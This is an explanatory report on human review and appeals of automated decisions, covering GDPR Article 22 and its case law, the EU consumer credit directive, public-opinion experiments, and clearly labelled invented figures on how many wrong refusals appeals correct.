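# Human review of automated decisions, and how far appeals to a human can be relied on

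## How a person can review an automated decision, and what an appeal has to achieve

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes or largely determines, such as refusing credit or closing an account. Banks, employers, insurers, online platforms and government agencies all issue them, and some are wrong. Lawmakers usually respond by requiring that a person take part before the decision takes effect, or that the affected person be able to appeal, which means asking someone to look again at a decision already made. The reviewer is whoever does the checking, at either point.

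### A refused application

An algorithm at a Berlin bank rejected a customer's credit card application without explanation. According to MTR Legal's *Bank must pay fine for violating GDPR*, the man had a high regular income and a good score with Schufa, the German credit bureau, so he asked the bank for the reason. Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, fined the bank 300,000 euros for breaking the transparency rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making* quotes her as saying, "Those affected must be able to understand the automated decision." In September 2025, Hamburg's regulator fined another financial company 492,000 euros after its software also rejected creditworthy applicants and the company explained the decisions poorly, according to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

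A fine punishes the bank's conduct but doesn't settle whether the customer should have had the card. To settle that, somebody has to decide his application again. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, sets out how to do this, and EU countries must apply it through national law from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023).

Suppose a woman applies for a loan under those rules. The lender's software refuses her because its estimate of her chance of repaying falls below the lender's cut-off. The lender must tell her without delay that it has refused her, that it assessed her automatically, that she has a right to human assessment, and how she can contest the result. She asks for an explanation, which must be comprehensible and cover the logic of the processing, and learns from it that the lender's file still shows a debt she cleared last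 year. She points this out and asks for a review. An employee reads the corrected file and decides again. The same article allows the employee to approve the loan only if the borrower is likely to meet her obligations. If the employee also refuses her, she can take her complaint to a regulator or a court, and her appeal ends when they have ruled or when she gives up.

### Three places for a human

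The earliest review happens before the decision takes effect, when a person must approve it or can change it. Lawyers and engineers call this a human in the loop. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) cites a count of over forty US government policies that require human oversight or involvement in algorithmic decisions. Checking in advance protects people who would never complain, but it is expensive because someone has to look at every case, including those nobody would have disputed.

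Internal review on request uses human time only when somebody objects. The loan applicant used this route. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) expect most disputes to end at this stage, through negotiation between the individual and the decision maker. The weakness of this route is that the reviewer works for the body that made the decision.

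A regulator, ombudsman or court has no such tie, but it is slow. In Austria, an energy supplier refused a customer an electricity contract because of an automated credit score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the privacy group noyb complained on the customer's behalf on 29 August 2024, and the data protection authority ruled the scoring unlawful almost thirteen months later, on 25 September 2025.

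Most legal rights to human review, including the one in Article 22 of the GDPR, depend on the term "solely automated decision", which means a decision in which no person takes a meaningful part. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the law professor Aziz Huq (2020) points out that no decision fits the term if it is taken literally, because people choose a model's design, label its training data and keep it running. He instead reads the term as being about when people are involved. The woman with the cleared debt wants a person to judge her case after the machine has classified her, and it is little comfort to her that an engineer tuned the software two years ago.

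### Why lawmakers want a person there

Crootof and her co-authors identify nine roles that a regulator might want the human to play. Some, such as preserving jobs or slowing a process down, have little to do with the interests of the person affected. Most of the case for review rests on four of the nine, which call for rather different reviewers.

The most obvious purpose of an appeal is to correct errors. From October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. The system flagged claimants and sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked. When no reply came, the state began to take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involved at any stage. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit put the error rate at 93%. *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq's essay for the magazine Psyche, puts it at roughly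 85% of 40,195 accusations. Where staff worked alongside the system, the rate was still about 44%. The two sets of cases may have differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of what the staff added, but they evidently caught many errors.

Unusual circumstances belong in the same category. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is usually sensible but wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. To catch either sort of mistake, a reviewer needs the file the machine used, any relevant facts it lacked, the competence and time to weigh them, and the authority to change the outcome. This report uses "meaningful human involvement" to mean review by someone who has all of these.

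Huq doubts that accuracy can justify a general right to a human. He argues that machine-learning tools often make fewer errors overall than people on tasks both can perform. He also cites research, going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl in 1954, in which human review of even a simple statistical tool tended to add mistakes. The value of a review depends largely on whether the reviewer has information the machine lacked, such as the cleared debt, or is an employee rereading the same figures with only an opinion to add.

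Respect for the person is a separate argument for human involvement, and it can hold even where the machine is more accurate. Crootof and her co-authors trace it to the worry that a decision made from data reduces somebody to a "data shadow". In the strong version, the mere presence of a human decider shows respect, so any human will do. In the weaker version, respect depends on what the human does, such as considering the individual's situation and letting her respond, so a clerk who approves refusals in bulk is not enough. Huq has a good reply to the strong version, which is that a hurried official who judges you, and may take a dislike to you, can be more humiliating than an impersonal machine. This reply doesn't refute the weaker version, but meeting that version's standard takes far more staff time.

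People also want someone to answer for a decision. Crootof and her co-authors think responsibility can legitimately fall on a reviewer who has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final call. A reviewer without these is only somebody to blame. The researcher M.C. Elish named this arrangement a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash, because the human takes the blame and so protects the technology.

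The last reason is the chance to be heard. In 1970 the US Supreme Court sided with John Kelly, whose welfare payments New York City had stopped without a full hearing. *Contestability and Law* presents this judgment as a foundation of the right to contest. A reviewer who serves this purpose has to give reasons, listen to the reply before deciding, and be able to change her mind. Huq also doubts that participation for its own sake, with no effect on the result, can support a right to a human decision, and he notes that other software may explain a complex model better than any person could.

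### The White House Blueprint

In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which held that people should be able to opt out of automated systems where appropriate and reach a person who can quickly consider and remedy problems. The Blueprint argued that even a carefully tested system will fail in some cases, and that somebody should be there to deal with them. It conceded that "People make mistakes" and that a human fallback would not always have the right answer, but it still supported human review as a check on automated systems. It called for training against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It also called for organisations to publish how long people waited for a human and how well the process worked.

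The Blueprint set expectations but was not binding. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, and The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* judged the Blueprint "likely no longer operative". It remains on an archive site, labelled as historical material. Route Fifty's *Trump axes Biden’s AI executive order* (2025) repeats an earlier warning from Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former official in Biden's White House science office, that removing the related guidance for federal agencies would leave no protections at all. The new administration ordered officials to revise and reissue that guidance, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025). Congress had passed little on the subject, and several states began to write their own rules.

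### The steps of an appeal

The Blueprint's tests are still useful for seeing where an appeal can fail, because they cover the whole process, not just the review itself.

An appeal process starts with notice, which means telling the affected person that a decision has been made, that a machine made it or contributed to it, and how to appeal. A message sent to a mailbox nobody opens is not enough. The White House wanted notices to be brief and clear, and wanted organisations to test whether people could find and understand them.

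A person appealing a decision also needs reasons that help show whether it was wrong. A lender who says "pay off your other loan and apply again" is assuming that the refusal was correct. Freiesleben and colleagues call this recourse, and distinguish it from contesting, where the applicant maintains that the refusal was a mistake. They identify three kinds of evidence that should reverse a decision by the lender's own standards: false data about the applicant, neglected facts that would have changed the result, and equally well-supported models that give a different result for her. She can supply the first two if she knows what data the lender used, but she needs the lender to disclose the third. They argue that common techniques for explaining a model's output, even combined with common sense, show only that the model errs somewhere among cases similar to hers.

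She then has to file an appeal, which takes time, confidence and sometimes money. Huq worries in Psyche that people who have these will file most of the appeals. He uses the example of predicted exam grades. If wealthier parents challenge low marks that were deserved, and fallible reviewers raise them, appeals add errors and benefit families who were already advantaged.

Reviews of automated decisions vary in scope. In a fresh review, the reviewer decides the case anew, while a narrower review only checks the first decision for faults. Even a fresh review can suffer from anchoring, in which a figure or verdict the reviewer has already seen influences their own judgement. A blind review avoids this by keeping the first decision from the reviewer. Huq observes that the GDPR does not settle whether "meaningful" review means reconsidering the merits or checking the procedure. The difference matters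 to someone whose lender followed its procedure perfectly but reached the wrong decision about her.

A person who wins an appeal still needs a remedy. One of the Blueprint's examples is a patient who could not get pain medication because hospital software had confused her medication history with her dog's. Even after she tracked down the explanation, the doctors were afraid to override the system, and she went without the medication. Under the Blueprint, an effective remedy means that the new decision reaches every part of the system and the organisation undoes the effects of the old one.

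Finally, the same fault may have affected other people who never appealed. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors throughout a system. Michigan eventually reversed about 44,000 fraud cases and refunded $21 million, according to an Associated Press report that Crootof and her co-authors cite. Huq prefers compulsory audits to waiting for complaints, because the people who complain are an unrepresentative group. The audits would measure how often a system errs and whom the errors affect.

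### How many wrong refusals an appeal corrects

For the individual decisions, leaving aside the repair of the system, the steps combine by multiplication:

share of wrong refusals corrected = share who learn they can appeal × share of those who do appeal × share of those appeals the reviewer gets right

Every share here refers to people the machine wrongly refused, and the formula assumes that the organisation carries out each reversal. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "wrongly refused". It can mean that the applicant would have repaid, or that her true chance of repaying, given the facts about her, was above the lender's cut-off. A lender can hardly observe whether a refused applicant would have repaid, because she never got the loan.

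The following numbers are therefore invented. A lender's software refuses 10,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly, and 60% of everyone refused receives notice.

| Invented figures | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Learn they can appeal | 1,200 (60%) | 4,800 (60%) | 6,000 |
| Appeal | 120 (10%) | 240 (5%) | 360 |
| Reviewer reverses | 84 (70%) | 48 (20%) | 132 |

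Appeals correct 84 of the 2,000 wrong refusals, or 4.2%. Perfect reviewers would raise that only to 120 (6%). Notifying everybody, with the original reviewers, would correct 140 (7%), and doubling the share who appeal would correct 168 (8.4%). The appeal rate has the most room to grow, and while it stays at 10%, better notice and reviewing cannot raise the share of wrong refusals corrected above 10%.

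The reviewers also grant 48 loans that the software had rightly refused, so the number of wrong decisions falls by just 36, from 2,000 to 1,964. It is tempting to conclude that the lender should have people check every refusal in advance. With the same accuracy, those reviewers would rescue 1,400 wrongly refused applicants and wrongly approve 1,600 others, leaving 2,200 wrong decisions, more than the machine made alone. (This counts a loan wrongly given as equal to one wrongly withheld, and few applicants would accept that exchange rate.)

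Organisations that publish figures on appeals tend to prefer the overturn rate, the share of decided appeals in which the original decision changes. Here it is 132 out of 360, or about 37%, although only 20% of the refusals were wrong. The rate is higher because wrongly refused people were more likely to appeal and because 48 of the reversals were mistaken. A reader could not work out from the 37% that 1,916 of the 2,000 people the machine wrongly refused still had no loan.

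## What people say they want when a machine decides against them

The public seems to like appeals about as much as lawmakers do. In late 2024 two British research bodies, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, asked a national sample what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI. The resulting report, *How do people feel about AI?*, found that 65% chose procedures for appealing AI decisions and 61% chose more information on how AI systems had made decisions about them. Only laws and regulation were more popular, at 72%.

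This is a good survey, as surveys go. The institutes invited 5,650 people from a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research had picked at random, and 3,513 took part between 25 October and 24 November. People without internet access could answer by telephone. The institutes over-recruited people with low incomes, people with few digital skills, and Black and Asian people, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

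The question was easy to say yes to, though, because people could tick as many options as they liked, and the option about appeals did not mention a price, a delay or who would hear them. Someone who would be content for a second computer to check the first could have ticked it too. *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute's press release for the survey, describes the result as "support for the right to appeal". That slightly overstates the finding, which was that people said appeals would make them more comfortable.

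One item did involve a trade-off. The institutes told people that many AI systems aim to decide faster and more accurately than a human can, but that nobody may be able to explain the result. Even so, 62% thought decisions should always come with an explanation, and only 8% put accuracy above explanation. Some 37% thought humans, not computers, should make these decisions, the most popular answer among people aged 55 and over.

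Some people also see advantages in automated decisions. When asked about software that predicts whether someone will repay a loan, 44% of respondents thought it less likely than people to discriminate, and 41% expected less human error. But 59% worried that it would not account for differences between individuals, a concern that a human reviewer is supposed to address.

People who want to be able to appeal won't necessarily do so. Only 24% had heard of AI that assesses loan applicants, and 18% of AI that assesses welfare claims. People who don't know that such software exists are unlikely to ask whether it got their case wrong. Overall, 63% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions that affect their lives, but this rose to 68% among people on lower incomes and 69% among those with few digital skills. If Huq is right that confident and well-off people will file most of the appeals, these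 more uneasy groups will appeal less often.

### Choosing between invented procedures

To find out what kind of appeal people want, researchers have to make them choose between trade-offs. A common method is the choice-based conjoint experiment, in which each participant picks between two hypothetical procedures whose features vary at random.

Suppose the decision is a refused university place. In procedure A, a person decides the application afresh, which takes four weeks and costs £50. In procedure B, another algorithm checks the first one's work by tomorrow, for nothing. The participant picks one, then sees another pair with the features reshuffled, and so on. Because a computer draws the features at random, the procedures with a human reviewer are on average no slower or dearer than the ones without. If participants still pick them more often, the human must be the reason. The simplest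 measure is a subtraction:

effect of a human reviewer = share of human-reviewed procedures chosen − share of algorithm-reviewed procedures chosen

If participants choose 60% of the options with a human reviewer and 40% of those without one (invented figures), the effect is 20 percentage points. A minority who insist on a human, among a majority who choose mainly on speed, could produce the same effect, so the result doesn't show that 60% of people want a human. It also depends on the range of options tested. If the slowest review in the experiment takes three days, speed will look unimportant, and the researcher will have learned little about people who wait three months.

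Henrietta Lyons and colleagues at the University of Melbourne studied appeals in *What's the Appeal?* (2022) by varying who reviews an algorithm's decision, how the review works and how long it takes. People preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a prompt result.

When people have to choose, they ask for much more than a human reviewer. They want to take part in the review and get a quick answer. These wishes conflict because a reviewer who hears from every applicant before deciding gets through fewer cases, so people further down the queue wait longer. Conjoint experiments are good at showing which of these features people value most, but participants don't have to work out how to staff the appeals office.

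These results do not show a general preference for human deciders. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) summarises a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) in which students rated admissions decisions by an algorithm as fairer and less biased than those of a human committee. The two findings are compatible, because a student might be happy for software to sort every application by the same rules and still want a person to look again at hers.

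### The chance to contest, with and without a human

A different kind of experiment suggests that the human matters less. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) described a bank's loan process to 267 people recruited online. Everybody read about Kim, an invented applicant the bank had refused, and then rated how fair the process was on a scale coded from −3 to 3.

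The researchers varied the description at random. In some versions the process was fully automated, and in others a bank employee checked the decision whenever the software's confidence was low. Some versions explained the refusal. Kim also had one of three ways forward:

- no appeal, because of time constraints;
- an appeal in which Kim could object and supply new information, which went back to whoever or whatever had decided the first time;
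- an appeal to a different human, who would make a completely new decision from the original information.

Being able to contest the decision clearly raised ratings of the procedure's fairness. The appeal accounted for about 14% of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained (partial eta squared = 0.14), which is large for a few sentences in a vignette. Human oversight of the first decision had no detectable effect (p = 0.95), and a test comparing the evidence for and against an effect favoured no effect by about seven to one. Exploratory analyses suggested that adding the employee made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased.

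This contradicts Lyons and colleagues less than it first appears to, because the two studies described humans in different roles. Yurrita and colleagues' employee was a human in the loop, who checked doubtful cases before the decision went out, and readers could not tell whether the employee had seen Kim's file. Lyons and colleagues asked about a reviewer on appeal, whose whole job is to consider the case in front of them.

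The third version in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment also offered an appeal to a human, but it scored no better overall than sending new information back to the original decider. This comparison is hard to interpret because the appeal to a human added no new facts, while the other appeal did but usually without involving a new person. If people value both, the effects could cancel out. No participant read about an appeal in which a different person looks at a corrected file, which is what the woman with the cleared debt needs. The two appeals did differ on one item, whether the process was ethical, and the researchers think this may reflect a wish for a human in the review. It was one of many unplanned comparisons, so it deserves only a little weight.

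It also matters whether people are asked to compare procedures. Each of Yurrita and colleagues' participants rated a single procedure, while a conjoint experiment puts a human and an algorithm side by side and so draws attention to the difference. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) similarly found, in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, that the style of explanation for an algorithmic decision affected people's sense of justice mainly when they had seen several styles. A preference that appears only in a comparison can still be real, but in ordinary life a refused applicant gets only one procedure.

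The written answers also make the null result harder to interpret. Whichever version they had read, 75 of the 267 people asked for more human involvement, and 47 wanted Kim to be able to discuss the case with a person. Others liked the machine for its speed (47) or because they thought it would remove human bias (39). In an earlier round with 58 people, 28 said they would contest the factors behind a refusal or the weight the bank gave them, while only 10 would contest the use of AI itself.

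Studies also disagree on whether appeals raise perceived fairness. Yurrita and colleagues cite an experiment by Vaccaro and colleagues in which none of the appeal designs raised it among social media users.

### How much human is enough

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach studied government decisions rather than bank decisions. They recruited 1,598 Americans from an online marketplace for paid tasks and described decisions about where to send police patrols, which pupils a school should admit and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one way of dividing the work between a human and an algorithm, applied to all three settings, and rated it from 1 to 7. The descriptions didn't include appeals or the outcome of any particular case.

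| Who decides | Perceived fairness | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Human who always does their own analysis, with an algorithm's assessment | 5.20 | 5.2 |
| Human who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Algorithm alone, with no human override | 4.64 | 4.83 |

An attentive human helped by a machine scored highest, and a machine alone scored lowest. The differences were statistically significant but small. The highest and lowest scores were 0.56 of a point apart on a seven-point scale, an effect size (r) of 0.155, and the difference between a human alone and a machine alone had an r of 0.068. All four arrangements scored above the midpoint. The participants were not very representative of Americans, since 63% were men and more than three quarters had a degree.

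In the third row, a human who usually goes with the algorithm without analysing the case scored about the same for fairness as a human who does all the work. This is a reason to doubt public approval as a test of good oversight. Lawyers would struggle to call the first reviewer's role meaningful human involvement, but a company could use such a reviewer to look fair at the lowest cost.

The fourth row is more encouraging for defenders of human deciders. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach checked whether people disliked the pure machine because they expected it to make more mistakes. Participants rated humans and machines as about equally accurate, and the machine still ranked lowest for fairness after the researchers allowed for those ratings, so something else about having no human at all bothered people. It may be the loss of dignity that Crootof and her co-authors describe, though the experiment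 can't confirm that.

### Why people might prefer a human

None of this shows that human reviewers are good at reviewing. People in these experiments were judging descriptions, and they had no way to know how often a reviewer would be right. Their beliefs about accuracy are not much of a guide. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that their participants underrated the machine, and the arrangement those participants thought most accurate, a human adding their own judgement to an algorithm's, is the one that Huq says has tended to add mistakes. (How reviewers perform when researchers test them is a separate body of evidence.)

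A less flattering reason for wanting a human reviewer is that people may see a human as easier to influence than an algorithm. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose this in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, arguing that people want control over the process because it improves their chances of a favourable outcome. In their online study, people with a greater desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. Participants valued talking to a reviewer because they could influence the reviewer and because it helped make sure they were understood.

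Those two motives affect accuracy differently. The woman with the cleared debt needs to be understood, and a conversation lets her supply a fact that the machine lacked. A man whom the lender rightly refused has no such fact, but he has just as much reason to prefer a human, whom he may win over with charm, persistence or a sad story. The invented lender in the previous section wrongly granted 48 loans on appeal, and all 48 borrowers would presumably have said that human review works very well.

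People therefore have good reason to want a human reviewer, but their wanting one is a poor argument that human reviewers reduce the number of wrong decisions. Policymakers have been quick to treat that wish as evidence that review works. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on algorithmic decisions, found that most proposed the usual routes, such as complaints, ombudsmen and human review. Few considered whether these routes, designed to catch human errors and biases, would work on an opaque algorithm. The paper also warns that using more technology to review decisions would probably attract the same complaints about dignity and individual treatment as the original decisions.

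### The value of being heard

Researchers on procedural justice, the study of what makes people regard a process as fair, argue that an appeal should do more than correct errors. The psychologist John Thibaut and the lawyer Laurens Walker studied legal disputes in the 1970s, and work in their tradition has found that people who had a strong influence over the process were more likely to accept a bad outcome as fair. Tom Tyler, a psychologist who extended this work to the police and courts, argues that people judge authorities by how they reach decisions and whether they treat people with respect. People take rude or careless treatment as a sign that they don't count for much in the group. Tyler also links perceived fairness to whether people obey the law.

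On this view, a hearing can be worthwhile even for people who should lose their appeal. Of the 360 people who appealed to the hypothetical lender, 240 had been rightly refused. An honest reviewer would have to refuse them again, but could still listen to them, check that there had been no mistake and explain the refusal. Many people would prefer that to a second automated email.

The reply is a strong one, but an appeal still has to get cases right. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite work by Tyler and Sevier (2014) in which fair procedures seemed legitimate partly because they produced more accurate outcomes. Lyons and colleagues' participants valued interaction in part because they thought it could influence the reviewer. If a bank told applicants in advance that the reviewer would listen carefully but never change a decision, probably few would bother to turn up.

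A bank that doesn't tell them is more worrying. If being heard makes people more willing to accept a refusal, an organisation can gain acceptance without correcting anything. Suppose the invented lender gave all 360 appellants a patient hearing and reversed none of its decisions. The 120 appellants it had wrongly refused would still have no loan, but fewer of them might go on to a regulator or a court, and the lender's satisfaction scores could rise. Huq's doubt about participation that cannot affect the result applies here with some force, because the hearing would do harm by making applicants less willing to complain.

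Fairness ratings cannot be used to detect such a scheme, because they measure the feeling it exploits. Someone outside the organisation would have to check whether reviewers change decisions when the facts justify it.

There is some evidence that people are not so easily reassured. Yurrita and colleagues asked participants whether Kim had a voice in the process. The average answer was −1.84 with no appeal, −0.81 with the right to object with new information, and −0.65 with a new human reviewer. Both appeals helped, but people still said, on balance, that Kim had no real voice. Scores for whether Kim had influence over the outcome were lower, at −1.21 and −1.30 respectively. These participants had only read about an appeal on a screen, though, and someone who has just spent half an hour with a sympathetic bank employee may be more forgiving.

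## The European right to contest an automated decision

In Europe, Article 22 of the GDPR lets people contest an automated decision, give their side and have a human review it. This is close to what people asked for in the experiments. But the right applies only under narrow conditions, and the organisation that made the decision designs most of the review.

### Where the rule came from

In March 1974 the newspaper Le Monde reported on SAFARI, a French government project to link its files on citizens through a single identification number. The outcry led to a government commission and, in January 1978, to a data protection law. Its opening article required computing to serve every citizen without harming human identity, human rights, privacy or liberty. The next article barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality to judge their behaviour. Public bodies and companies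 could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

A third article let people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated processing when an organisation used the results against them. It applied even if a human had also taken part, so it was broader than Article 22 is today. France has kept its special rule for the courts. French law still prohibits algorithmic decisions in the legal domain, according to *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) by the Dutch data protection authority (AP).

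In 1990 the European Commission proposed a rule on automated decisions for all member states. Its main reason was that people should have some influence over decisions that matter to them, and they lose it when a powerful institution decides from their "data shadow" alone. In 1992 the Commission added another reason, the risk of what is now called automation bias. Sophisticated software produces results that look objective, so an official may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

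Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive served the first reason much better than the second. It gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them, for instance their creditworthiness or performance at work. In 1992 the Commission had worried about officials who defer to a computer, but their decisions were arguably not "solely" automated and so fell outside the article. The safeguards were also weak. A company could automate a decision about a contract if it granted the customer's request or had suitable safeguards, such as a way for her to put her point of view, but the directive did not expressly require a human to read what she said.

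The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018 and added the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision. The reasons in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, seem closer to quality control. They say organisations should use sound statistical methods, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. As Huq points out, the GDPR also binds organisations directly, without the need for national legislation.

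### The text of Article 22

The first paragraph gives everyone "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if that decision has legal effects or similarly significant effects on them. Losing a state benefit is a legal effect. The recitals' examples of decisions with similarly significant effects are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

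Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a ban or an opt-out. Huq reads it as an opt-out "on its face", which would let a company automate freely until somebody objected. European regulators read it as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice sided with them in 2023, holding that a breach can occur even if nobody invokes the right. The Court's reading far better protects people who don't know that software refused them, because they can't opt out.

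There are three exceptions. An organisation may leave a decision entirely to a machine if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

"Necessary" is the hardest of these conditions to define. The regulators' joint guidelines interpret it narrowly, so a company cannot rely on the contract exception if it could achieve the same end by less intrusive means. The guidelines give the example of an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job. It might qualify if it cannot practically find suitable candidates without first using software to remove irrelevant applications.

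Where an organisation relies on contract or consent, the third paragraph requires it to let the person at least obtain human intervention from the organisation, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights do not automatically apply where a law authorises the automation. That law must contain suitable safeguards, but the legislature chooses them, so someone automatically refused a government benefit may have a weaker claim to human intervention than someone automatically refused a credit card. The fourth paragraph restricts the use of sensitive data, such as health records, in any of these decisions.

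Other articles require an organisation that makes solely automated decisions to tell people so, and to give them meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

### What a reviewer has to do

Suppose the lender in the earlier example relies on the contract exception, and the woman with the cleared debt asks for human review. Article 22 makes the lender responsible for the review, so the reviewer can be an employee, and the article does not require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the software. The regulators' guidelines, which are influential but not binding, add that the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the applicant.

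Article 22 does not specify what standard the reviewer should apply, and it does not require a fresh review, let alone one done without seeing the automated score. The reviewer can start from the score and look for a reason to depart from it, which makes anchoring more likely.

Under the GDPR, an organisation must report what it has done about a request within one month, though it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. It normally cannot charge a fee. The refusal stands in the meantime, so a correct answer after three months may be of little use to someone buying a flat.

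### A human who signs the refusals

The right to contest a decision under Article 22 depends on whether the decision was based "solely" on automated processing. Two lenders might use the same software. The first sends out the software's refusals directly and has to offer human intervention to anyone who objects. The second pays an employee to click "confirm" on 300 refusals a day, which gives him at most about 90 seconds for each. If the second lender can pass this off as human decision-making, its applicants have no right to contest under Article 22, and it saves money both by keeping reviews short and by avoiding appeals.

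Regulators do not accept token human review as a way around Article 22. The AP quotes the joint guidelines, under which a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the machine's output without any real influence over it, the decision is still solely automated. This is hard for an applicant to detect, because the letter has a name at the bottom and only the lender knows that the review took 90 seconds. An Amsterdam court made Uber show what its reviewers had done, but only after drivers sued over their closed accounts.

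When a reviewer does take a meaningful part in a decision, it lawfully falls outside Article 22, even if he is tired, biased or wrong. The applicant then cannot use the article to demand that a second person review the decision afterwards, even though the first never heard from her and did not know about the cleared debt. She can still ask the lender to correct its data or complain to a regulator.

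Lawmakers can close this gap by not limiting the right to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The 2023 consumer credit directive gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, so a lender can't avoid the obligation by adding a clerk to the process.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

Splitting an automated decision between two companies used to make it harder to contest, much as adding a token human reviewer did. A German applicant, whom the court papers call OQ, was refused a loan after the credit bureau Schufa gave the lender a negative assessment. OQ asked Schufa what data it held and how it had used them. Schufa disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not Schufa.

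This left the applicant stuck, because the lender didn't know how Schufa had worked out the score, and Schufa, which did know, claimed it had made no decision. The lender could also point to an employee who had taken the decision. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reasoned in 2014, under the older law, that a score was not an automated decision if a human still made the final decision.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice closed most of this gap. It held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges read "decision" broadly because a narrow reading would have let companies get round Article 22 and left applicants asking lenders for information that only the bureau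 had. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) describes the case as the first on Article 22 to come before the Court. The provision had gone untested there for about five years, and its predecessor for over two decades before that.

The Court did not define "strongly". A lender that follows the score in 99% of cases clearly qualifies, but it is debatable whether one whose staff depart from it in a quarter of cases does. The ruling also concerned a score passed from one company to another. Its reasoning seems to fit a bank whose employee defers to the bank's own software, but a court would have to extend the ruling to that situation.

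If the score is the decision, the credit bureau has to provide the human intervention. Schufa's employee can correct a wrong score but can't approve a loan. This helps the woman with the cleared debt if the old debt is still in the bureau's records, since every lender that asks for her score would get the corrected one. If the mistake is in her own lender's file, an appeal to the bureau won't correct it.

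### What the applicant can ask to have explained

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. She asked how the credit company had reached its assessment, and the dispute over the answer went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in February 2025.

The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step in the process would meet this requirement. The judges linked this right of access to the right to contest, because people need to understand a decision before they can usefully challenge it.

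A Swedish case in Biber's chapter illustrates the difference between full disclosure and useful explanation. The municipality of Trelleborg used software to decide applications for social assistance, and refused to release its source code to a journalist, Freddi Ramel, saying it was a trade secret. He appealed, and the court ordered the municipality to make the code public. Source code is valuable to an expert looking for faults that affect many people, but most applicants for sickness benefit would get more from two paragraphs of plain explanation.

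The Court suggested that a company might satisfy its duty by explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would help the woman with the cleared debt, because if the lender told her that she would have got the loan without the debt, she would know exactly what to dispute. But such an explanation would not reveal that an equally good model would have accepted her.

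A company can still object that an answer would expose trade secrets, but it can no longer decide the matter itself. Dun & Bradstreet would have to give the information it believes is protected to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest against the customer's. This is fair to both sides but requires a lot of procedure for a dispute over a phone contract of 10 euros a month.

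### The Dutch draft tests

The case law establishes that a human must be able to influence the outcome, but it gives managers little help in designing that person's job. The AP tried to give more guidance in a draft published for consultation in March 2025, with a revised version planned for later that year. The draft mostly concerns people who take part before a decision takes effect, but the AP considers its tests also relevant to a review on request.

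The AP first asks whether reviewers have, or can get, more information than the algorithm had, and whether they may correct or disregard the algorithm's data. In its examples, software flags a payment as fraud because of a misplaced comma, or a warehouse worker as slow because she clocked in late after a dentist's appointment. A person with access to the facts would see the mistake at once. The AP warns that a decision may still count as solely automated if reviewers are not free to judge which facts are relevant.

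Reviewers also need room to disagree with the algorithm, which can be hard to provide. For example, an interviewer may think a candidate lacks leadership, then learn that an algorithm gave her a 9 for it based on her cover letter. He may defer to the score because it is easier to put in a report than his impression. The AP suggests deciding in advance which factors are suitable for an algorithm to assess, such as years of experience, and which need a person.

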